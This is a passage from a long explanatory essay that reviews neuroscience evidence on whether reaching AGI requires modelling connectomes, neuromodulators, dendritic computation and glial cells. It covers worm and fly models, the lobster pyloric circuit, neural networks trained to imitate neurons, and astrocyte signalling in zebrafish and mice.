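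The team then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the connectome. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But the model predicted the size of the responses very poorly. Its R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, and some pairs had a strong response where the model predicted almost none.

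The model may have had the wrong signs and strengths for its connections, so the researchers fitted these to the measurements without adding any connections that the connectome lacked. The match improved but remained poor. They next tested mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. Signals in these worms followed the wiring more closely than in normal worms, though still not closely. In 53 pairs, one neuron affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these neurons communicate outside the wiring. Some of these signals took less than a second.

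The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Activating it caused strong responses in three types of neuron, where the wiring model predicted almost none. These responses were weak or absent in the mutants, and all three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

This result and the success of the fly model come from very different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond at all, in two well-studied circuits with clear paths from the senses to the muscles. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron would respond, across most of the head. A model can be good at predicting whether a neuron responds but bad at predicting how strongly. The worms were also immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible had left them less active than normal.

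### A second network made of chemicals

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where such wireless signals could go. They used laboratory tests to identify which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and kept 92 pairings of a neuropeptide gene with a receptor gene. They then used gene activity data to determine which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have its receptor. Finally, they ruled out links between neurons that were too far apart.

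Even when limited to short-range links, the map contained 34% of all possible links between the worm's neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 5% of the pairs with a short-range neuropeptide link also have a synaptic connection. One pair of cells has no chemical synapses but many neuropeptide links in both directions.

These are possible links, and many may carry no signal most of the time. But the general pattern is unlikely to be specific to one species. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compared *C. elegans* with two related worms and found that only 2–8% of each species' neuropeptide links were unique to it.

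It is harder to know how much of this applies to people. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues point out that most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and have receptors for others. The worm has about 150 genes for neuropeptide receptors, similar to the human number. But neuropeptides drift through the fluid between cells, and Randi and colleagues suggest that this may make them slower, weaker or more local in a large brain than in a worm about a millimetre long.

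Neurons can also affect each other electrically without ordinary synapses, through gap junctions and electric fields. A gap junction is a set of tiny channels that join two neurons and let current flow directly between them, in proportion to the difference in their voltages. Some connectomes include gap junctions, but the fly brain model did not account for them. Electric fields arise when active neurons change the voltage of the fluid around them, which shifts the voltage across their neighbours' membranes. The shift is usually small, so it matters most for neurons already close to firing. Simple equations describe both effects, but a modeller needs to know where the gap junctions are and how strong each effect is.

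### One circuit, several rhythms

The missing details can change what a circuit does even when its wiring stays the same. The best-known example is a small group of neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Three kinds of neurons fire in a repeating order, producing the pyloric rhythm. One kind sets the pace and inhibits the other two, which fire when the inhibition wears off, one sooner than the other.

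Neuromodulators can make this circuit produce many different patterns. They alter the channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, which changes how readily the neuron fires, how long it keeps firing and how it recovers from inhibition. They also strengthen or weaken synapses, so a connection that has almost no effect in one chemical state can become important in another. Even with a perfect map of the circuit, predicting the rhythm would therefore require knowing which neuromodulators were present.

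Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed in a simulation how much the neurons' own properties matter. They kept the strengths of all the synapses the same and swapped in different versions of the neurons. Depending on the versions, the circuit produced a normal rhythm, an irregular one, one with two neurons firing in the wrong order, or one in which only a single neuron fired. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* also found that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses, the part of the circuit that a connectome records, better than changes to the neurons' own channels.

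### Many circuits, one rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder ran the 2004 simulation mainly to find out how precisely an animal has to tune its circuit. They simplified the circuit to three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no effect to an overwhelming one, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About 20% of the circuits made the neurons fire in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of the 20 million circuits, 452,516 matched on every feature. The successful circuits included every combination of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, but the seventh almost always had to be weak.

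*Models Wagging the Dog* questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can establish how animals build real ones. Measurements from animals provide some independent evidence that real circuits vary. The density of a given type of channel in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between individuals. More recent simulations also found wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of the allowed range across a set of circuits with closely matched rhythms.

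The details still matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test. A synapse could be strong or weak only if other parts of the circuit compensated, so choosing each value separately from its working range would often produce a broken circuit.

Circuits that look identical may also stop behaving alike when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how disturbing a circuit, for example by injecting current, can expose differences that its normal rhythm hides. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) treats this as a practical problem for controlling such circuits, because neurons that behave alike in isolation can react unpredictably to the same change in their connections. Prinz and her co-authors noted about their own results that a circuit that has to work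 under several neuromodulators probably has fewer acceptable settings than one that produces a single rhythm.

### What a connectome fixes

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general problem mathematically. They used two artificial networks, a "teacher" that represents the brain and a "student" that represents the researcher's model. The student has the teacher's connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how easily each becomes active. They asked whether the student's activity would match the teacher's.

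A wiring diagram might not be enough to predict a network's activity. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 3. It responds if its threshold is 2 but stays silent if its threshold is 4, even though the wiring is the same. That difference affects every neuron further along, and in a network with loops, the effects also return to where they started. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* concludes that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity.

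Recording a few neurons can greatly improve predictions made from a connectome. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the rest far better than chance. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. For example, the neurons that track which way a fly is facing mostly represent a single angle, so recording a few of them reveals a lot about the others. The method worked in networks based on this circuit and on a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. Without the connectome, the recordings were not enough for the student to predict the activity of the other neurons.

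Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to predict. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between the real and recovered activity was 0.85. With 80% of the connections it fell to 0.38, because there were many more unknown connection strengths and so more ways to do the task. With rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Brains have sparse wiring, and synapse counts give some idea of strength, so both results are encouraging for connectome-based models.

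But in these simulations, the model and the "brain" follow the same kind of equation, and only some of the numbers are unknown. Neuroscientists don't have that advantage. A few recordings can help find a missing threshold, but they may not be enough if the brain has neuropeptides and the model doesn't. The worm experiment suggests that missing mechanisms are a real problem, since adjusting the strengths of the known connections did not make the predictions accurate.

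### Copying a brain or replacing its parts

Most of this evidence is discouraging for copying a particular brain. The wiring allows many patterns of activity, and the copy has to produce the right one in every chemical state the brain might be in. Reproducing normal behaviour isn't enough, because a model with the wrong settings can behave correctly until something disturbs it. Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation would also exclude the fly models that detect motion by a mechanism the fly doesn't use.

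The same evidence gives AGI developers more freedom. If hundreds of thousands of settings produce the same stomach rhythm, an engineer who needs the rhythm can use any of them, and training is a way to find one. The fly vision model goes further, because it detects motion without gap junctions, neuromodulators or glia. The lobster simulation left out less. Each of its neurons had eight kinds of membrane channel, so it showed that the exact amounts of each can vary, but not that the channels themselves can be replaced.

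Both examples are also far from general intelligence. A three-phase rhythm and an estimate of motion are narrow functions that researchers can define and measure. Nobody knows whether reasoning or planning can tolerate as much variation. A mechanism that makes little difference to a stomach or an eye may be important for abilities that need the whole brain.

Neuromodulation is the strongest candidate here for something AGI needs, because any generally intelligent system has to use the same parts differently in different situations. But it doesn't look like something that engineers would long fail to supply. A neuromodulator that makes neurons more responsive could enter the artificial unit as one extra number m:

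y = f(m Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Many units could share the same m, which could change slowly as circumstances change. A network can also get information about its situation through ordinary input, as when a language model with fixed weights translates or writes code depending on the request. Neuropeptides would require more numbers like m, perhaps one for each of the worm's 92 pairings. The difficult part is finding out what each chemical does in a real brain, which an engineer training a network for a task doesn't need to do.

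A faithful copy might need details beyond glia and neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, the concentrations of charged atoms, the way signalling molecules spread, and even the shapes of individual molecules. Experts disagree about whether a model must also include the body. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle these questions. They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, and collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Researchers could then build models with and without each detail and see which ones respond correctly to disturbances the models have not encountered.

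## How much computing a single neuron does

The fly brain model gave each neuron a single voltage, as if all its synapses were in the same place. The artificial unit similarly simplifies by adding all its inputs together. In real neurons, the inputs are spread along branching dendrites, which are especially long in people. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* compares human and rodent pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in the second and third of its six layers. The human cells have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite each, and the rodent cells have 5.5.

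Dendrites combine signals as they carry them to the cell body, so one neuron may do computation that would take many artificial units. If dendrites only carried signals, their length would matter little to AI.

### How a branch computes

An active synapse lets charged atoms through the membrane and changes the voltage around it. The change shrinks as it spreads, because current leaks out. Two synapses on the same branch therefore affect each other more than two on different branches.

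Many excitatory synapses have two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open whenever the sending neuron releases its chemical. NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be high already, because at rest a magnesium atom blocks their channel. The unblocked fraction is

B = 1 / (1 + [Mg] e^(−γV) / 3.57)

where V is the local voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium, and γ sets how steeply the block lifts. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, modelled human neurons with [Mg] = 1 and γ = 0.077. With these values, B is about 1% at −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20.

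An input to a quiet branch therefore produces almost no current through its NMDA receptors, while an input that arrives just after several neighbours produces much more. The extra current raises the voltage, which unblocks more receptors, which raises the voltage again. With enough inputs, this feedback produces a large local response called an "NMDA spike". The inputs don't have to arrive at exactly the same moment, because NMDA currents last for tens of milliseconds.

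Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, simulated one branch of a human neuron and activated more and more of its synapses at once. Up to about 35 synapses, the total response was smaller than the sum of the separate responses. Beyond that, it rose steeply and exceeded the sum. When the researchers gave the same branch synapses with the properties measured in rats, the response showed no such jump, even with 50 active.

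A dendritic branch can thus act as a sub-unit that responds strongly only when enough of its own inputs coincide. Suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch, and C and D on another. If each branch needs both its inputs to respond strongly, and a strong response from either branch makes the neuron fire, the neuron computes "(A and B) or (C and D)". Comparing a single weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold can't do this. If A + B and C + D both exceed the threshold, then A + C and B + D can't both stay below it, because the two pairs of sums have the same total. In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel described the pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network, with the branches as the first layer and the cell body as the second.

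The number of sub-units in a neuron is harder to determine because its branches are only partly independent. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes counting how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without the spikes affecting each other. This count is a lower limit, because if the spikes happened at different times, the number of sub-units could approach the number of branches.

Most of the evidence for these ideas comes from computer models and slices of brain tissue. Halilovic's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* describes recordings from the dendrites of living mice, which a team led by the neuroscientist Attila Losonczy reported in July 2026. The mice ran on wheels through virtual environments while the researchers measured voltage in different parts of individual neurons in the hippocampus. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity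 mostly matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved a reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did.

These results are good evidence that dendrites sometimes compute separately in a working brain. They also suggest that in familiar conditions, the cell body's activity is a fairly good guide to what the whole neuron is doing.

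### A function that one artificial unit cannot compute

The classic test of what a unit can compute is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that early artificial networks could compute "and", "or" and "not" but couldn't compute XOR.

The reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it needs:

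- b ≤ 0, so that it stays off with no input;
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that either input alone turns it on;
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that both together leave it off.

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition.

Three units can do it. The function f again turns negative totals into zero. One unit computes h₁ = f(x₁ + x₂), another computes h₂ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a third computes f(h₁ − 2h₂). If only one input is 1, then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0.

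A single unit could also do it if its f rose and then fell, so that the unit responded more strongly to a total of 1 than to a total of 2. In 2020, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues found a response of this kind in human dendrites, which produced brief calcium spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when it was stronger. According to *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020), theirs was one of the first two studies to record directly from the dendrites of human cortical neurons.

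Li and colleagues used an equation for these spikes that shows how sharp the effect is. The current behind a spike is multiplied by

K = e^(−(v + 36) / 11.7)

where v is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the spike begins, and −36 is the threshold. K is 1 at the threshold, but only 0.43 at 10 millivolts above it and 0.18 at 20 millivolts above.

Gidon and colleagues recorded the calcium spikes in real cells, but they demonstrated XOR in a computer model. Li and colleagues tested the idea in models of three human neurons with irregular, more realistic inputs. Activating either of two groups of synapses could make the neuron fire, but activating both held its voltage too high for it to produce separate spikes. When they repeated the simulation of one cell with different random inputs, the full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of every 20 runs. But XOR failed completely when all the synapses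 were active at the same instant, because the voltage fell too quickly. The researchers say experiments on living neurons still need to show whether this happens with the inputs a brain provides.

A single neuron can compute XOR, which a single ordinary artificial unit can't. But the difference is tiny in engineering terms, since adding two more units removes it. Dendrites could be a barrier to AGI only if they do something much harder to replace.

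### Training a network to imitate a neuron

To measure how much computing a whole neuron does, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a neuron would fire. They published the work in 2021, and it is the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

The neuron was itself a detailed computer model, based on a pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. The model divided the cell's dendrites into many small compartments, with equations for the current flowing between them and for the channels in each compartment's membrane. Beniaguev and his colleagues sent it random excitatory and inhibitory inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its voltage and spikes.

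They then gave an artificial network the same inputs. For each millisecond, the network had to predict whether the neuron would fire and the voltage at its cell body. The most successful design was a temporal convolutional network, in which each layer detects patterns over a short stretch of time in the output of the layer below.

The researchers measured the accuracy of spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A network with seven layers of 128 units each, given the last 153 milliseconds of input, reached an AUC of 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

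The team set 0.9910 as the standard for a good imitation and tried networks of different sizes. Those that met the standard had between five and eight layers. Imitating a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, similar to those in the fly model, took just one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output).

Removing the NMDA receptors made the neuron much easier to imitate. The researchers increased the rate of the remaining inputs so that the neuron fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, using only the previous 43 milliseconds of input, now scored 0.9913. The neuron still had its elaborate shape and all the other channels in its dendrites, so most of the extra depth depended on the NMDA receptors. The neuron also became easier to imitate when the researchers confined its synapses to a smaller part of its dendritic tree.

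In a separate test, a small network with only four hidden units was enough to imitate a single branch with nine synapses. The branch's effect on the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses became active. One of the hidden units responded most strongly to inputs that moved along the branch towards the cell body. The network predicted the effect of different orders with a correlation of 0.99, although it had trained only on random inputs.

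The full seven-layer network also worked on new patterns, such as inputs concentrated on one part of the dendrites or arriving in synchronised waves, so it had learned something fairly general about how the cell combines its inputs. It ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, partly because it used graphics chips.

But even an AUC of 0.99 leaves room for mistakes, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, there are 999 milliseconds without a spike for each one with a spike. At an AUC of 0.99, an average of about ten of those 999 would score higher than the millisecond with the spike. Many of those ten may be within a few milliseconds of the spike.

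Beniaguev and his colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound, since a smaller network with the right design might have done equally well. The result therefore does not show that modelling the neuron takes five layers. They thought the bound might be fairly tight, because their method had produced a very small network for the integrate-and-fire neuron.

### Human and rat neurons

Human neurons might be even harder to imitate than rat neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues, including all three of the 2021 researchers, tested this in a study published in final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. They also used computer models rather than recordings of living cells firing. They modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from their measured shapes, with three per species from each of four depths in the cortex.

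The researchers kept the size of the artificial network the same and measured how well it could imitate each neuron. The network had three layers of 128 units. They converted its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log₁₀(100) = 2. Neurons that are harder to imitate have a higher FCI. An AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, 0.99 gives 0.5, and 0.9 gives 1.

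The average was 0.380 for the human neurons and 0.224 for the rat neurons. All 12 human cells scored higher than all 12 rat cells, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Converted back into AUC, the averages are about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. The network fell short of perfect prediction by twice as much for the human neurons, but it predicted both kinds very well.

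Among 58 measurements of the cells' shapes, the total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, accounting for 74% of its variation. Adding the length of the longest section between two branching points raised this to 81%. Large, branching trees probably make it easier for different regions to work separately. Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 measurements explain the index completely, but this isn't meaningful, because 23 measurements and a constant can exactly fit any values for only 24 cells.

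Human synapses also made the model cells of both species more complex. In the models, human NMDA receptors let through more current than rat ones and responded more steeply to voltage. Either difference alone had only a slight effect, so the two seem to work mainly in combination. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that not all researchers agree that human NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

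Aizenbud and colleagues also left out spikes generated by channels in the dendrites, including the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues had recorded, because few models of such spikes have been checked against experiments. Adding those channels might widen or narrow the gap between the species. Rats have excitable dendrites too. Jones, in *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function*, describes a study that found sodium spikes in the dendrites of both species.

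The index depends on the network used for the test, since a much more powerful network would imitate every neuron well and a much weaker one would fail on all of them. The researchers also tested some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, and the ranking stayed about the same. This supports the comparison between species, but the index is still not an absolute measure of how much computing a neuron does.

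*FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the published study, shows that the three-layer network scored above 0.992 on every cell, including the most complex human ones, so it would have met the 2021 standard of 0.9910. The comparison is not exact, because the newer models had simpler dendrites and received different inputs, but it is still a reason not to treat "five to eight layers" as a fixed property of cortical neurons.

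AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a press release from the Hebrew University, suggests that complex neurons may help explain human cognition. This is plausible, but the study compared only two species, which also differ in many other ways, including their number of neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues propose studying non-human primates in future work. If the neurons of other large primates are about as hard to imitate as human ones, the complexity of human neurons would do little to explain why people have language and mathematics and those animals don't.

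### Much smaller imitations

The networks of 2021 had millions of parameters, partly because they were general-purpose designs with nothing about neurons built in. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues designed a model to reflect how real neurons combine inputs in complicated ways and retain traces of earlier inputs for different lengths of time.

The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a set of memory values, m. At each step it updates them by the rule

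m(t) = λ m(t−1) + (1 − λ) MLP(s(t), m(t−1))

s(t) is the current input from the synapses, and the MLP is a small network of ordinary artificial units that combines this input with the existing memories. Each memory has its own λ, which sets how much of its old value is kept at each step. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which uses the same model, gives λ = e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of a step and τ is the memory's timescale. After 10 milliseconds without new input, a memory with a timescale of 10 milliseconds keeps 37% of its value, while one with a timescale of 150 milliseconds keeps 94%. The neuron's output depends on the updated memories.

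A version of the ELM neuron with only a few thousand parameters matched the spikes of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell to the millisecond. So the 2021 upper bound was not tight, at least when measured in parameters. Counting layers is less useful here because the ELM neuron reruns its small network at every time step, which lets it build up complicated responses over time.

A few thousand parameters is also fewer than the number of synapses on the neuron itself, which Beniaguev puts at about 10,000 for a typical cortical cell. In the 2021 simulations, all the excitatory synapses had the same maximum strength, so a model of a cell that had learned from experience might need another number for each synapse. Even so, the rules for combining inputs would probably not take much more space to store than the synaptic strengths. If neurons of the same type follow similar rules, many of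 them could share one set.

### From a complex neuron to AGI

These studies refute the idea that one neuron is equivalent to one artificial unit. They are also some of the best evidence that artificial units can do what a neuron does, because every measurement of the neuron's depth or complexity came from training a network of ordinary units to reproduce its behaviour. For dendrites, the mechanism claim therefore becomes a claim about size. A machine that had to reproduce every neuron this way would need more computing power than a count of neurons suggests, but how much more depends on whether each neuron requires millions of parameters or a few thousand.

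A machine may not have to reproduce everything a neuron does, because some of the neuron's complexity may play no part in thought. In a computer chip, for example, predicting a transistor's exact voltage takes complicated equations, and an artificial neural network trained to do it would need many parameters. But the program running on the chip depends only on whether the voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, so an engineer could run the same program on other hardware while ignoring nearly all of the transistor's behaviour.

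The imitation experiments don't show which details of a neuron's behaviour matter to its computation, like the 0 or 1 in a digital circuit, and which are incidental, like the exact voltage. They train a network to match every spike to the millisecond, whether or not other neurons would respond differently to a slightly later spike. Because the inputs are random, the network also has to learn how the cell responds to many combinations that may never occur in an animal. Complex behaviour isn't necessarily useful, either. A cell that fired according to an arbitrary, scrambled rule would be very hard to imitate but would probably contribute nothing to intelligence.

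Brains evolved, so unlike chips they need not have a clean boundary between the useful behaviour and the rest. The recordings from living mice make it likely that animals use some dendritic computing. Losonczy suspects that the arrangement of branches gives the brain more power than extra neurons of a simpler kind would. Even if he is right, engineers may not need to copy that arrangement. Packing several units into one cell helps to keep a brain compact, which Kokotajlo gave as a reason for its intricacy, but a data centre can use more units instead. Researchers have also built artificial networks with dendrite-like units, in case the arrangement itself proves useful.

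The sceptic has a better argument about learning, because all these imitations reproduce a neuron whose synapses and channels are fixed. A real neuron changes with experience, and its dendrites influence how it changes. The strengthening of a synapse depends on the calcium that builds up around it, which depends on the voltage in its branch and the activity of neighbouring synapses. Beniaguev's thesis describes experiments in which a whole branch, not just one synapse, became more responsive. It adds that a cortical neuron may in effect select about 1,000 strong inputs from some 100,000 axons within reach.

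A network that predicts a neuron's spikes today doesn't predict how the neuron's responses will change by next week. A copy of a particular brain would need the rules governing those changes. AGI would need some way to learn, but artificial networks already have a different one. Dendrites would be a barrier to AGI only if their way of learning achieved something essential that training artificial networks can't, and experiments on how well a network can imitate a fixed neuron don't test this.

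## What glial cells contribute

Even a perfect model of every neuron would leave out about half the cells in the human brain, most of them glia. Recent experiments show that astrocytes, one kind of glia, can change how a circuit works and what an animal does. Neuroscientists had long thought that glia only supported neurons. Sceptics can use these experiments to support the mechanism claim, since most artificial networks have no part modelled on glia.

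### The kinds of glia and their numbers

The brain has three main kinds of glia. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. Microglia are immune cells that clear debris and remove some synapses as the brain develops. Astrocytes soak up used transmitters and excess potassium around synapses and supply neurons with fuel.

Astrocytes are also well placed to influence signalling. Up to 90% of synapses in mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch beside them, according to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* reports that a single human astrocyte may reach as many as 2 million synapses.

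*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) reviews 150 years of cell counting and concludes that the human brain has fewer than 100 billion glia, and fewer glia than neurons. Many books and articles wrongly state that glia outnumber neurons by ten to one or more. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, for example, quotes a widely used textbook that put the ratio between 10 and 50. The newer counts come from dissolving tissue and counting nuclei, but older counts from sliced tissue never supported such high ratios either. They had always pointed to about one glial cell per neuron, with totals between 40 and 130 billion.

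A 2009 study found about 171 billion cells in the human brain, of which about 86 billion were neurons, according to BioNumbers' *Overall non-neuronal/neuronal ratio in adult brain*. Some of the other 85 billion or so belong to blood vessels and are not glia. The ratio of glia to neurons varies between brain regions. BioNumbers' *Ratio between number of glia cells and number of neurons* gives 38.9 billion glia and 26.3 billion neurons for the neocortex of adult men, or about three glia for every two neurons.

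The corrected counts refute the crude argument that AI researchers have ignored nine-tenths of the brain's cells, but they don't measure how much each glial cell contributes.

### From norepinephrine to a weaker synapse

Astrocytes don't fire spikes, so researchers follow their activity by watching the calcium inside them. In 1989 Steve Finkbeiner, a student at Yale, added glutamate, the brain's most common excitatory transmitter, to a dish of astrocytes, and waves of calcium spread from one cell to the next. In living mice, lights and touches to the whiskers triggered calcium responses only some of the time. In 2013 and 2014, two teams found that startling a mouse triggered them reliably. A startled animal releases norepinephrine across much of its brain, according to Quanta Magazine, which tells this history.

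Researchers have since worked out what happens next:

1. Norepinephrine binds to α1-adrenergic receptors on the astrocyte.
2. Calcium rises throughout the astrocyte over several seconds.
3. The astrocyte releases ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, into the surrounding fluid.
4. Two enzymes on the outside of cells turn the ATP into adenosine. The first cuts off two of its three phosphate groups, and the second cuts off the last one.
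5. Adenosine binds to receptors on neurons. At some synapses, this makes a spike less likely to release transmitter. In other circuits, it excites neurons that inhibit the rest.

Norepinephrine also excites some circuits directly, and much faster, so a burst of it can produce a quick increase in activity followed by a slower decrease. Engineers would recognise this arrangement, in which one signal starts a process and also starts the delayed process that ends it. Neuroscientists call it feedforward inhibition, and circuits of neurons do the same thing within milliseconds.

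### How a zebrafish gives up

The best evidence that this pathway affects behaviour comes from zebrafish larvae. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) paralysed the fish and recorded the swimming commands reaching their tails. They projected moving stripes beneath each fish to simulate drifting with a current. At first, each attempt to swim shifted the stripes as real swimming would. Then they stopped the stripes from responding, so every attempt seemed to fail.

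The fish tried harder for a while and then gave up. While the stripes remained unresponsive, the fish alternated between active periods averaging 36 seconds and passive ones averaging 24 seconds. Certain norepinephrine neurons in the hindbrain responded to the failed attempts, and calcium built up in nearby radial astrocytes, the zebrafish counterpart of mammalian astrocytes. The calcium began to rise before the fish stopped swimming and peaked just afterwards.

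To test whether this was a coincidence, Mu and colleagues interfered with the cells. They used a laser to kill about 300 of the roughly 1,000 astrocytes that reach the relevant part of the hindbrain, and the fish then spent half as much time passive as before. Killing 300 neurons at random had no significant effect. (Quanta Magazine exaggerates in saying that the fish never stopped swimming after the treatment.) The researchers also gave about 1% of the astrocytes a channel that lets in calcium when exposed to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. When they added capsaicin, calcium surged across the wider population of astrocytes. Although their swimming was working normally, the fish became passive more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.3% for untreated fish in the same situation.

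The astrocytes' part in this behaviour resembles a leaky counter:

c(t) = λ c(t−1) + F(t)

Here c is the count, F(t) is 1 if the attempt at step t fails and 0 if it succeeds, and λ is the share of the old count that remains after each step. The fish gives up when c passes a threshold. Suppose the fish makes one attempt per second, λ is 0.95 and the threshold is 15. If every attempt fails, the fish gives up after 28 seconds. If only every second attempt fails, c never rises above about 10.3 and the fish keeps swimming. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a signal that builds slowly and decays over time can distinguish persistent failure from occasional failure.

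Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, investigated how the astrocytes stop the swimming, which Mu and colleagues had not found out, by blocking the steps one at a time. When they blocked α1 receptors, the fish still swam harder at first but were less likely to give up. Blocking β receptors, which also respond to norepinephrine, made the initial burst of effort much weaker. The fast effect of norepinephrine, harder swimming, therefore depends on different receptors from the slow effect, giving up.

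A fluorescent sensor showed ATP rising around the astrocytes soon after calcium rose inside them. The team then gave other fish an inactive form of ATP that ultraviolet light switches on, and these fish gave up sooner than untreated fish under the same light. Fish became more persistent when the team blocked the enzyme that completes the conversion of ATP to adenosine, or gave them caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, but not when it blocked the receptors for ATP itself. The adenosine appears to act mainly by exciting a group of neurons that inhibit swimming. Caffeine reduced the activity of these neurons but did not stop it, so either the dose was too low or another signal also reaches them.

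Drugs such as caffeine spread through the whole brain and may have side effects, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish in which astrocytes, but not neurons, made a protein that pumps calcium out of the cell. These fish released less ATP during failed attempts and stayed passive for less time.

The circuit is also involved when zebrafish run short of oxygen. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* found that its norepinephrine neurons, which activate astrocytes, drive much of the resulting change in swimming.

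### Mouse synapses and fly astrocytes

*Science* published the study by Chen and colleagues in May 2025 alongside two others that had appeared as preprints in 2024. In one of them, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) found almost the same pathway in slices of mouse hippocampus.

Researchers had known for decades that norepinephrine weakens synapses there, and most assumed it acted on the neurons. Lefton and colleagues tested this by deleting the gene for the relevant receptor from one kind of cell at a time. Norepinephrine still weakened the synapses when they deleted the gene from most of the neurons, but had no effect when they deleted it from astrocytes. It also had no effect in mice that lacked the enzyme for making adenosine from ATP, although adenosine itself still weakened their synapses. When the researchers used light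 to make norepinephrine fibres fire once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

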